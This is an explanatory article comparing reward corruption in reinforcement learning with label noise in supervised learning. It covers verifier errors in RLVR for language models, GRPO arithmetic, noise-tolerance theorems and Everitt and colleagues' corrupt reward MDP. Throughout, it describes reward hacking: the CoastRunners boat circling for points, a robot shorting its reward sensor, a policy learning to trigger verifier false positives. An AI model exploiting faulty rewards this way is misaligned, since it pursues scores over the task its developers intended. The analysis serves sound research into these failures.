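# Corrupted rewards in reinforcement learning compared with label noise in supervised learning

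## How labels and rewards reach a learner, and how they go wrong

Most machine learning systems improve by learning from outside judgements. In supervised learning these are labels, the answers attached to examples, and in reinforcement learning they are rewards, numbers that score what the system has just done. The person, program or other model that produces them is the evaluator, and evaluators make mistakes. PRM800K, for example, is a collection of judgements about mathematical reasoning, made carefully by well-trained annotators. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, reports that about 20% of PRM800K's annotations are still wrong.

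When an evaluator is sometimes wrong, the effect on the learner depends largely on how the judgements reach it. A small share of wrong judgements should do only a small amount of damage if the learner just copies them. But if training steers the learner toward the errors, even a rare one can end up determining most of what the system does.

### Two training loops

Supervised learning starts from a pile of examples. In the account by Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, inputs x come from some fixed probability distribution D(x): scanned letters, say, or credit card applications. Someone or something attaches an output y to each input, perhaps with occasional mistakes. The learning algorithm then searches for a function h that predicts y from x with the smallest expected loss,

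Σ D(x) · L(y, h(x)), summed over all inputs x,

where L is a penalty for wrong predictions (in classification, usually 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit). The term to watch is D(x). An input that turns up often counts for a lot and a rare one counts for little, and nothing the learner does changes how often either turns up. If annotators mislabel 2% of the examples, the learner meets that 2%, and meets the same 2% on its next pass through the data.

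A reinforcement learner receives rewards for what it tries instead of a set of labeled examples. Barto and Dietterich illustrate this with people looking for mobile phone reception in an unfamiliar place, who walk around watching the signal indicator and stop where the signal is strongest. Each reading scores only the spot where they are standing and doesn't show where the best spot is, or even which way to move. The searcher chooses which location x to measure next, and the aim is to find the location x* where the reward R(x) is highest.

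Suppose the indicator is faulty in one corner of the building and shows full strength where there is no signal. A supervised learner mapping reception over the whole building would get that corner wrong, but this would add to its average error only in proportion to the corner's size. Someone looking for the best spot would walk to that corner and go back there next time. Barto and Dietterich observe that a very poor approximation of R can still be useful if its maximum is in the right place. But an approximation that is excellent almost everywhere can be useless because of one false peak. A false dip does much less harm, unless it covers x*.

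Most reinforcement learning problems unfold over many steps. The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states (the situations an agent can be in), actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward. The agent's policy is the rule, often a neural network, by which it chooses actions. Training then goes round as follows:

1. The policy chooses an action in the current state.
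2. The environment moves to a new state.
3. The evaluator scores the result.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which scored well become more likely.
5. The adjusted policy acts, and so determines which states and actions the evaluator will score next.

Supervised learning has nothing that corresponds to step 5.

The score in step 3 may not be the one the designers intended. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward, which the designers intend and the agent does not see directly, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. Reward corruption is any difference between the two, whatever its cause: a software bug, a broken sensor, a deceived supervisor, or a boat-racing game that rewards an agent for circling a lagoon instead of finishing the race. Most reinforcement learning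 methods allow for some noise in the reward, but Everitt and colleagues consider a harder problem, in which the observed reward may be wrong even on average.

### Rewards for language models

Language models fit the same loop. The model is the policy, the state is the query plus the text written so far, and the actions together form a response. Developers used to get the reward mainly from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a simpler method that replaces the reward model with a verifier. The verifier is a program that checks, for instance, whether the final answer matches an answer key, and the response earns the reward if it passes.

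A verifier produces a false positive when it accepts a wrong response and a false negative when it rejects a right one. If the key reads "1/2" and the model answers "0.5", a checker that compares strings may produce a false negative. As an example of false positives, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites language-model judges that approved a response containing only a colon. Which error is more common varies a good deal. On one set of mathematics problems in the survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi find four sources of error: the answer key may be wrong, the software may extract the wrong part of the response, the checker may misjudge, or the policy may have enough access to alter the checker.

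What happens to a verdict after that depends on the training algorithm. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The model writes a group of G responses to one query, 64 of them in that paper, and the evaluator scores each. Every response then gets an advantage,

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage is entirely a matter of how a response compares with its peers from the same prompt.

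Suppose two of eight responses are right and the verifier makes no mistakes. The average reward is 0.25, each right response gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the verifier instead accepts one of the wrong responses, that response's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, and the advantage of each right response falls to the same value. When a query is too hard for the model and all eight responses are wrong, a perfect verifier gives them all zero reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A single false positive in that group gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest in any of these cases. Some variants of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation, but the order of these advantages stays the same.

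Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* that every wrong label adds to the loss in ordinary classification. In RLVR, a wrong answer key can mislead the model only if the model sometimes produces the wrong answer the key lists. If it never does, every response scores zero and the query is wasted. Yang and colleagues call such labels inactive, and call a wrong label active when the model has some chance of generating it.

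*DeepSeekMath* also describes supervised and reinforcement learning updates in the same form, as an average over training examples of a weight times the direction that makes the example more likely. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples that people selected, and the weight is always 1. GRPO samples examples from the current policy, and the weight is the advantage, apart from a term that keeps the policy near a reference model. The two methods therefore differ in where the data come from and how the reward weights them. The data source and the weighting can vary separately. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, for example, developers draw responses from a frozen copy of the starting model and train on the ones with correct answers.

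### Kinds of error

Researchers classify label noise, meaning wrong labels in a supervised training set, by what the chance of a wrong label depends on. Wrong labels might come, for example, from a clerk typing in handwritten postcodes digit by digit.

- Uniform noise has one fixed rate, and every wrong class is equally likely. The clerk's finger slips now and then and lands on any other key.
- Class-dependent noise varies with the true class and with nothing else. The clerk tends to type 1 for 7, however clearly the sender wrote it.
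- Input-dependent noise varies with the particular example as well. The clerk goes wrong on the smudged digits.

A single table of probabilities T_ij, the chance that an example of class i receives label j, fully describes uniform and class-dependent noise. For input-dependent noise, the table becomes a function of the input x. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that the simpler models assume every example of a class is equally likely to be mislabeled. Few annotators make mistakes that way, and *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) treats input-dependent noise as the better model of real annotation errors. Input-dependent noise is also harder to simulate. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reported that most algorithms of the time handled only noise that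 does not depend on the input, and *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) found far fewer artificial versions of input-dependent noise than of the simpler kinds. Much of what is known about tolerance to wrong labels therefore comes from experiments in which labels were flipped at random, regardless of the input.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for verifiers. A random error, given whether the response is correct, does not depend on the query or the response. A systematic error does depend on them, so it recurs. For example, a tired teacher who ticks the wrong box on one script in twenty makes random errors, and pupils can do nothing to cause them. If a teacher instead gives full marks to anything long, the errors are systematic, and pupils can learn to cause them by writing long answers.

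Error rates therefore behave differently under random and systematic error. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts. Under random error, that share stays the same whatever the policy writes. Under systematic error, it depends on which wrong responses the policy is currently writing. Suppose a verifier accepts any response containing a certain word. If 1% of the policy's wrong responses contain the word, the false positive rate is 1%. If training raises that share to 90%, the false positive rate rises to 90% even though the verifier hasn't changed.

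Input-dependent label noise corresponds only partly to systematic verifier error. The clerk's mistakes on smudged digits recur, but a learner trained on the clerk's labels cannot cause more smudged digits to appear. A verifier error that depends on the query, such as a wrong answer key, is similar because the policy does not choose its queries. But the policy does write its responses, so it can learn to trigger or avoid an error that depends on the response. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitability therefore depends on both the verifier and the policy, and an audit of the verifier alone cannot determine it.

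### What it means to seek an error

Saying that a learner "seeks" errors can mean at least three things, and arguments on the subject often slide from one to another.

The weakest sense is amplification. The policy already produces some responses that the evaluator wrongly accepts, and each update makes them more likely. This follows from the GRPO arithmetic above, and it doesn't require the policy to have a goal or any information about the evaluator beyond the scores.

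A policy has to find an error in the reward through exploration, because an update can only reinforce a response that the policy has produced. Barto and Dietterich regard some exploration of this kind as unavoidable in reinforcement learning, because a learner cannot tell which of two actions is better without trying the worse one. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of language models as judges, estimates how often the policy finds an error by multiplying how often it writes a given kind of string by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. In the study's setup, a kind of string that the policy writes about 4% of the time and the judge accepts about 10% of the time yields roughly one wrongly rewarded response per training step. That is about 300 over a run of 300 steps, the scale at which the policy had exploited an earlier judge engineered for the experiment. For another judge,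 the rate stayed below 0.17 per step, so the researchers did not train against it.

The strongest sense is pursuit, where the model has some idea of what the evaluator rewards and acts on it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reserve the term "reward-seeking" for this, and stress that a model can take actions that reliably earn high reward without representing reward. Behaviour alone seldom shows whether a model is pursuing reward, because a model that aims at the grader's approval and one that aims at the intended task act identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. They therefore change what a model believes about its grader, by training it further on invented documents, and check whether its behaviour changes to match. A model that pursues reward would also be less limited by discovery, since it could reason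 about its evaluator and guess at loopholes that no update had reinforced.

The phrase "reward hacking" makes these senses even harder to tell apart. The LessWrong post *confusion around the term reward hacking* separates two common uses. In the first, training reinforces unwanted behaviour because a faulty reward function scores it highly. In the second, a finished model cheats on a task it is given. A faulty reward can cause this cheating, but so can training on documents about reward hacking. The term is most useful here in the narrower, training-time sense, in which observed reward rises while true reward falls or stalls.

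Researchers give three competing answers to the opening question. The first, which goes back to Everitt and colleagues, is that an agent that acts on its rewards drifts towards states where they are wrongly high and stays there, so even a few corrupt states can ruin its performance. The second is that wrong rewards mostly average out, as wrong labels do, and slow learning more than they change what the agent learns. This view motivates work such as *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which studies how much reward noise RLVR can tolerate. The third is that who chooses the data matters more than whether the learning is supervised or reinforcement learning. The key example is active learning, in which a supervised learner picks the examples that an evaluator will label.

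## Why supervised learning absorbs many wrong labels

The idea that wrong labels average out goes back to a result that Angluin and Laird published in 1988 for problems with two classes. The proof takes only a few lines in Diochnos (2026), *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, a survey chapter. Suppose each training label flips with probability p, whatever the example, and take a classifier whose true error rate is R. It can disagree with a noisy label in two ways. Either the label is right and the classifier is wrong, which has probability (1 − p)R, or the label has flipped and the classifier is right, which has probability p(1 − R). Together,

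error on noisy labels = (1 − p)R + p(1 − R) = p + (1 − 2p)R.

With p = 0.2 this comes to 0.2 + 0.6R. A perfect classifier disagrees with 20% of the noisy labels, one with a true error of 5% disagrees with 23%, and one with a true error of 10% disagrees with 26%. The noise raises these rates and narrows the gaps between them, but their order stays the same. A learner that minimizes disagreements is therefore still looking for the most accurate classifier, and it doesn't need to know which labels are wrong. This works for any p below one half. At one half, every classifier disagrees with 50% of the labels, and above it the least accurate classifier has the fewest disagreements.

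The squeezing does make learning slower. Two classifiers whose true errors differ by 5 points differ by only 3 points on the noisy labels, and it takes a larger sample to see the smaller gap. If the learner chooses from a finite set of H candidates, one of which is perfect, then

m ≥ 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2p)²)

examples are enough to bring the true error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor 1/(1 − 2p)² is about 2.8 at p = 0.2, 25 at p = 0.4 and 100 at p = 0.45. A learner with enough data loses no accuracy to this kind of noise, but "enough" grows very quickly as p approaches one half.

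### Several classes and uneven noise

The same counting works for K classes if the noise spreads evenly over the wrong ones. The error on noisy labels is then p + (1 − pK/(K − 1))R, so classifiers keep the same order as long as p is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for the ten digits. Even with 89% of the labels wrong, images of a given digit get the right label 11% of the time and each wrong label just under 10% of the time.

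With many classes, if every input has one definite true class, the best classifier stays the same exactly when the right label remains more common than any single wrong label at every input. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Label Noise*, even for noise that varies with the input.

The requirement is stricter when the true answer is uncertain. For example, 55% of patients with certain symptoms might have a disease, while the clinics that supply the labels miss a fifth of real cases and never report a false one. Only 44% of these patients would then have a positive label, and a learner that predicts the majority label would classify them all as healthy. Zhu and colleagues show that only evenly spread noise is harmless for every distribution of inputs and classes.

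The clinics' noise is class-dependent, and Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out how to undo it for two classes. Let a be the chance that a positive example gets a negative label and b the chance of the reverse, with a + b below 1. If a share q of the examples at some input are truly positive, the share with positive labels is (1 − a − b)q + b. That share passes one half when q passes

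(1/2 − b) / (1 − a − b).

For the clinics, a = 0.2 and b = 0, so the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.625. Patients whose true chance of disease lies between these values get the wrong answer, and the rest are unaffected.

The correction replaces the loss with a new one. If ℓ(t, +) and ℓ(t, −) are the ordinary losses of a prediction t under a positive and a negative label, the corrected losses are

ℓ̃(t, +) = [(1 − b) ℓ(t, +) − a ℓ(t, −)] / (1 − a − b)

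ℓ̃(t, −) = [(1 − a) ℓ(t, −) − b ℓ(t, +)] / (1 − a − b).

Suppose the classifier predicts disease. Its ordinary loss is 0 if the label is positive and 1 if it is negative. The corrected losses are −0.25 and 1. A patient who is ill has a positive label 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × 1 = 0, as it should be for a correct prediction. A healthy patient always has a negative label, so the loss is always 1. Averaged over many examples, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels, even though nobody has identified the wrong labels. Dividing by 1 − a − b makes the individual losses larger and more variable, so here too the learner needs more data when there is more noise.

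Natarajan and colleagues also give a simpler method, which keeps the ordinary loss but weights it by label. For the clinics, it weights mistakes on positive labels by 0.6 and mistakes on negative labels by 0.4, because negative labels are less reliable.

Both methods require the two flip rates, or a good substitute. Natarajan and colleagues chose the settings by cross-validation, keeping the values that best predicted held-out noisy labels. Accuracy mostly changed little when they supplied rates that were somewhat wrong. The more serious restriction is the assumption that errors depend only on the class. The same algebra also works for rewards with known error rates.

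### What trained networks do

These theorems describe a learner that finds the classifier with the fewest disagreements with the training labels, which training a neural network may or may not do. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained neural networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after adding up to 100 randomly labeled images for every correctly labeled one. At 100, only about 11 labels in 101 were right, compared with about 10 by pure chance. A small convolutional network still classified 91% of clean test digits correctly.

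They also tried noise that favoured particular wrong digits, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. Accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one, which matches the limit implied by the condition for many classes. They suggest that, within a batch of examples, the updates from random labels point in different directions and roughly cancel, while the updates from right labels add up.

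The 100-to-1 figure needs careful reading because Rolnick and colleagues added noisy labels to a fixed set of clean ones rather than replacing any. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed more clean labels as the noise grew, about 2,000 with 10 random labels per clean label and about 10,000 with 50. Rolnick and colleagues also assumed that no adversary chose the wrong labels.

Someone with a fixed budget for annotation faces a different situation, in which every wrong label takes the place of a right one. Recent experiments on language models are closer to this. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped a share of the labels in a set of reviews marked positive or negative, and then measured accuracy on the task:

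| Model | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Performance drops slightly when 20% of labels are flipped. In most cases it drops much more at 40%, where the factor 1 − 2p shrinks the gap between good and bad classifiers to a fifth of what it is with clean labels. Llama-2 did better with 30% of labels flipped than with none, so differences of a few points probably don't mean much.

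Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested how wrong labels affect a model that reads a message and picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle it. Trained on 2,818 examples with the original labels, the model scored 86.9%. Random wrong labels lowered the score by 0.2 points at a rate of 10%, 3.4 points at 20% and 8.7 points at 40%. Changing 20% of the labels to the option most easily confused with the right answer lowered it by 7.4 points, more than twice the drop from random errors at the same rate. Each result with wrong labels comes from a single training run.

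The right label was still the most common one in both of the 20% runs, so with unlimited data neither kind of error should have done any harm. The difference probably comes from how far the right label leads the runner-up. On a question with twelve options, random errors at 20% leave the right label with 80% and every other option with about 2%. If all the errors go to one option, the lead is 80% to 20%. In the theory of Zhu and colleagues, a learner needs more data when the lead is smaller, and Khan and Misri's estimates are consistent with this. They estimated that the whole training set was worth about 1,100 clean examples with random errors and about 450 with concentrated ones. They did not test sending the errors to a fixed but unrelated option, so how easily the wrong answer is confused with the right one may also matter, although Rolnick and colleagues had found that this made little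 difference on digits.

Networks are also large enough to memorise random labels. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) found that when they do, their test error grows with the amount of label noise and does not fall to zero with more data.

### Labels that are wrong only on some inputs

Suppose the annotators are always wrong in one region of inputs and always right elsewhere. Let e be the probability that an input falls in that region. A learner that copies the labels perfectly is wrong only in that region, so its error rate is e. If a learner disagrees with the labels on a share d of inputs, its true error rate is at most d + e, because whenever it is wrong, either it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong.

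For example, suppose the clerk typing in postcodes has never seen a 7 with a bar through it and enters every one as a 4. If crossed sevens make up 1% of the digits, a learner trained on the clerk's work will read them as fours and lose one percentage point of accuracy. Even if it makes this mistake every time and with complete confidence, the loss on this stream of post cannot exceed 1%, because each input counts only as often as it arrives. There was no such limit on the loss a faulty corner could cause the person looking for phone reception.

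Zhu and colleagues' main theorem extends this bound to annotators who are only sometimes wrong. Given enough data, a learner follows the most common label at each input, so e becomes the probability that an input's most common label is wrong. A learner that ignores the noise then loses at most e plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. No other method can guarantee much better from noisy labels alone, since any learner loses at least e(K − 1)/K in the worst case.

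This e can be very different from the share of wrong labels. CIFAR-10N is a set of small photographs in ten classes, labelled by people. In its noisiest version, 40% of the labels are wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that each image's most common label would be wrong for at most about 4% of images. They trained a linear classifier on these noisy labels, using image features from a network that had learned without labels, and it got 95.7% of test images right. The noise couldn't affect the features, and the classifier was too simple to memorise many of the wrong labels.

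The value of e can also exceed the overall share of wrong labels, by up to a factor of two, because at least half of the labels are wrong wherever the most common label is wrong. Diochnos constructs a case with two classes in which an adversary reaches this limit. The adversary picks a region with a probability of slightly more than ε and flips just over half of the labels there and no others. This corrupts only a little more than ε/2 of the data but forces an error of at least ε.

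The adversary's advantage depends entirely on being free to choose the examples. Diochnos also covers a weaker adversary, who gets a random subset of the examples, such as 20%, and decides whether to flip each label in it. A sample large enough to handle purely random flips is also large enough here. Each label this adversary chooses not to flip lowers the right classifier's count of disagreements by one, and lowers any bad classifier's count by at most one.

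### Errors that the learner takes as true

Label errors do not average out within the mislabeled region. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) corrupted the same data ten times and counted how often each example was mislabeled. Input-dependent noise repeatedly mislabeled the same examples, so collecting more labels from the same source would mostly repeat the errors.

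*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), on datasets that software extracts from scientific papers, makes the same distinction between random and systematic errors. If several papers report a quantity and one contains a slip, the correct values outnumber the wrong one. But a misread unit convention causes the same error for every paper that uses the convention, and once the wrong values are in the majority, no purely statistical test can distinguish them from the correct ones. Identifying them takes outside knowledge, such as the relevant physics or a record of where each value came from.

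Experiments on heart scans are consistent with this explanation. *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026) trained networks to outline parts of the heart, using training outlines that were partly wrong. An ordinary network still performed fairly well when the errors were random, but systematic errors did clearly more damage.

Such errors are also easy to miss, because the test labels usually come from the same annotators. A learner that copies the clerk's fours perfectly will score 100% against other labels by the same clerk. In *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), models appeared to perform well with up to 25% of their labels wrong, as long as the same errors appeared in the training and validation data.

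However, learners don't always copy all of a labeler's mistakes. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies student models that learn from a weaker teacher's imperfect labels and outperform the teacher. In the simple models it analyses, students do this partly by using their earlier training to learn difficult features that the teacher cannot capture. For some learners, then, e is a pessimistic figure. But *Trust Functions* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that such students still perform worse than models trained on true labels.

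### When the inputs change

The bound assumes that the mix of inputs is the same in use as in training. If the postcode reader moves to a country where everyone crosses their sevens, and sevens are a tenth of all digits, its loss rises from 1% to 10%. The clerk's labels and the classifier are unchanged, but the inputs that were mislabelled are now more common, so e as measured on the old post can't be used to bound the loss on the new post. *Trust Functions* cites evidence that confidently wrong labels from a weak teacher do far more harm under this kind of shift, and can even stop a student from learning properly.

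The learner loses more accuracy the more often new inputs fall in the mislabeled region. The postcode reader would be wrong every time if someone used it only on crossed sevens.

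## The case that an acting agent is drawn to wrong rewards

Unlike the postcode reader, a reinforcement learning agent chooses much of what it encounters, so it can keep returning to situations its evaluator scores incorrectly. Everitt and colleagues made the strongest version of this argument in 2017, starting from cases where an agent finds a situation in which its reward is wrong.

The best known case is an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent's reward was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the route, whether or not they finish the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% higher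 on average than human players. In a hypothetical example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward for as long as the robot stays there.

More experience doesn't help in either case, because these errors don't average out. The robot's reading is equally wrong every time it is in the shower.

### The corrupt reward MDP

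To analyse such cases, Everitt and colleagues define the corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP), a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. Each state has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1 and a corruption function C_s that turns this into the reward the agent receives.

The observed reward is therefore R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)). In an ordinary state, C_s doesn't change the reward. In the shower, it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. In the boat race, the true reward might depend on the boat's finishing position, and C_s raises the observed reward in the lagoon.

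The agent never sees R or C, and knows only that its environment belongs to some class of CRMDPs. The measure of its performance is regret,

Reg(π) = max over π′ of G(π′) − G(π),

where G(π) is the total true reward that policy π can expect over t steps. Worst-case regret is the largest value this takes in any environment in the class. With rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret per step also lies between 0 and 1. A robot that stands in a worthless shower when it could be baking cakes worth 1 per step has an average regret of 1.

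### Two worlds that look the same

Everitt and colleagues first prove a "No Free Lunch" theorem. If the class of environments allows every true reward function and every corruption function, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst policy's. The proof pairs each environment with another that has the same observed rewards but reversed true rewards.

1. Take any environment with true reward R and corruption C. In its twin, the true reward is 1 − R(s) in every state, and the corruption function is C_s(1 − x), which undoes the inversion and then corrupts the reward as before.
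2. The observed reward in the twin is C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)), exactly as in the original. The states and transitions also match, so any policy behaves identically in both.
3. Whenever the agent earns a true reward of r in the original, it would earn 1 − r in the twin. A policy that earns G over t steps in the original therefore earns t − G in the twin.
4. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in the original. The highest possible total in the twin is then t − m.
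5. The policy's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the twin. These add up to M − m whatever the policy does, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.
6. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the original. Applying the argument to the environment where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

A two-state example shows this. Suppose a robot's sensor reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. In one possible world, both readings are right. In another, both are wrong, because the kitchen is worth 1 and the shower 0. A robot that spends a share p of its time in the shower earns an average of p per step in the first world and 1 − p in the second. It could have earned 1 in either, so its regret per step is 1 − p in the first and p in the second. If the robot picks a room by a single coin toss and stays there, its expected regret is one half in both worlds,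 and no policy can guarantee less.

In one test environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), an agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered. It can also step onto a tile that puts a bucket over its head, which makes all the plants look watered. Leike, Martic and colleagues compare the bucket with a clever solution, such as a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. The agent cannot tell the two apart from the rewards alone.

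The theorem gives less support to the idea that agents are drawn to errors than it may seem to, because it applies to every policy, including one that ignores its rewards. It also has a counterpart for labels. If all the labels in a two-class problem might be inverted, a classifier with an error rate of x in one possible world has an error rate of 1 − x in the other, so no classifier can guarantee an error rate below 50%. Angluin and Laird avoided this by assuming that fewer than half of the labels are wrong. A fair comparison of the two kinds of learning needs a similar restriction on rewards.

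With only two states, such a restriction removes the problem. Everitt and colleagues consider observed rewards of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, where at most one state can be corrupt. The true rewards could then be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1. The agent cannot tell which, but the second state is at least as good as the first in all three cases, so choosing it loses no reward. The problem returns when there are more states.

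### Few errors in an easy environment

Everitt and colleagues first consider a restriction called limited corruption. The designers may have made some states safe, such as those where the robot is back in the laboratory. Of the other n states, at most q are corrupt.

They then make the environment easy in three ways. The agent can get from any state to any other, so it never gets stuck. It can stay in any state indefinitely. And good states are common, because for every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the n risky states have a true reward below δ. For instance, at most a tenth of them have a true reward below 0.1, and at least half have a true reward of 0.5 or more. An agent that picked one of these states at random and stayed there would get an average true reward of at least 0.5 per step.

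Everitt and colleagues could have assumed that every observed reward is within some small ε of the true one. An agent that maximises observed reward would then lose at most 2ε per step, because its chosen policy is at most ε worse than it looks and the best policy is at most ε better than it looks. They decided against this assumption because all their examples violate it, including the shower example, where the reading is as wrong as it can be.

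"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" analyses two idealised agents. One maximises observed reward, as Q-learning, a standard algorithm, ends up doing in simple settings. The other is a Bayesian agent that assigns a probability to every environment in the class, updates these probabilities as rewards come in, and chooses the actions with the highest expected true reward. This agent uses observed reward only as evidence of true reward, so it gains nothing from a broken sensor and will avoid a state it infers is probably corrupt.

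Even so, there are environments that meet all of these conditions in which both agents have a long-run average regret of

1 − 1/n.

An agent can choose among ten rooms whose sensors show rewards of 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1.0. Eight of the sensors are right, but the room that shows 1.0 has a true reward of 0.1, and the room that shows 0.1 has a true reward of 1.0. Good rooms are as common as the conditions require. The reward-maximising agent tries every room and settles in the one that shows 1.0. It earns a true reward of 0.1 per step when it could earn 1, so its regret is 0.9, or 1 − 1/10.

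The Bayesian agent may have prior probabilities that make very high readings doubtful, so that after seeing all ten rooms it favours the one that reads 0.8 over the one that reads 1.0. In another environment with the same ten readings, the room that reads 0.8 is really worth 0.1 and the room that reads 0.1 is really worth 1. The agent sees the same evidence there, makes the same choice and again loses 0.9 per step. The argument works for whichever room the agent favours, as long as it has a single favourite after exploring. Everitt and colleagues note that almost all priors produce a single favourite in some environment.

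The theorem needs only two corrupt states, however many states there are in total. With 1,000 risky states, two errors amount to 0.2% of them, and the regret can reach 0.999. If 0.2% of a classifier's equally likely inputs had wrong labels, it would lose at most 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. As the share of errors falls, the classifier's loss shrinks towards zero, but the agent's worst-case regret rises.

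### One wrong tile and one wrong label

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simulation on a grid of 25 tiles. One, two or four of them are goal tiles, with a true reward of 0.9. One tile is corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Empty tiles give a reward of 0.1, and walking into a wall gives 0. The agent can move in four directions or stay where it is, and the grid never resets.

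Two learning agents each ran 100 times, for a million steps per run. Both keep a running estimate of the long-term reward for each action on each tile. The Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest estimate 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. The softmax agent can pick any action, but is more likely to pick those with higher estimates.

| Goal tiles | Agent | Observed reward | True reward | Approximate time on the corrupt tile |
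|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.009 | 91% |
| 1 | Softmax | 0.671 | 0.035 | 64% |
| 2 | Q-learning | 0.921 | 0.031 | 89% |
| 2 | Softmax | 0.671 | 0.074 | 60% |
| 4 | Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 | 91% |
| 4 | Softmax | 0.657 | 0.111 | 55% |

The last column follows from the two before it because observed and true reward differ only on the corrupt tile, by 1, so the gap between their averages is roughly the share of time the agent spent there. A randomly moving agent would spend around 4% of its time on any one tile. The Q-learning agent spent about 91% of its time on the corrupt tile, although the observed reward there was only 0.1 higher than on a goal tile. If it had settled on a goal tile instead, with the same amount of random movement, its average true reward would have been about 0.83.

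A classifier with 25 equally likely inputs, one of them mislabeled, gets only that input wrong if it copies every label perfectly. It loses 4 percentage points of accuracy, which is the most it can lose to the wrong label. The Q-learning agent lost nearly everything on the grid, which had the same proportion of errors.

Both losses add up what the learner loses in each state, weighted by how often it is there. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) treats supervised learning as a special case of reinforcement learning. The state is the input, the action is the learner's choice of label, and the reward is 1 if the choice matches the label on file. A classifier trained this way also takes the corrupt reward, since it gives the wrong answer every time the mislabelled input appears. But its answers don't affect which input comes next,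 so that input still makes up only 4% of what it sees.

The softmax agent did a little better on true reward because it often took actions it did not rate highest, which also lowered its observed reward. This randomness does not protect an agent reliably. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment with two states, in which one action leads to an uncorrupted state with a reward just below 1 and every other action leads to a corrupt state. When there are many actions, an agent that chooses fairly randomly ends up in the corrupt state nearly all the time.

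The grid was designed so that the corrupt tile gives the highest reward reading. If that tile had read 0.8, a Q-learning agent that had explored properly would have settled on a goal tile and lost nothing. The simulation therefore shows what a reward maximiser does when the highest reading is wrong, not how often that happens.

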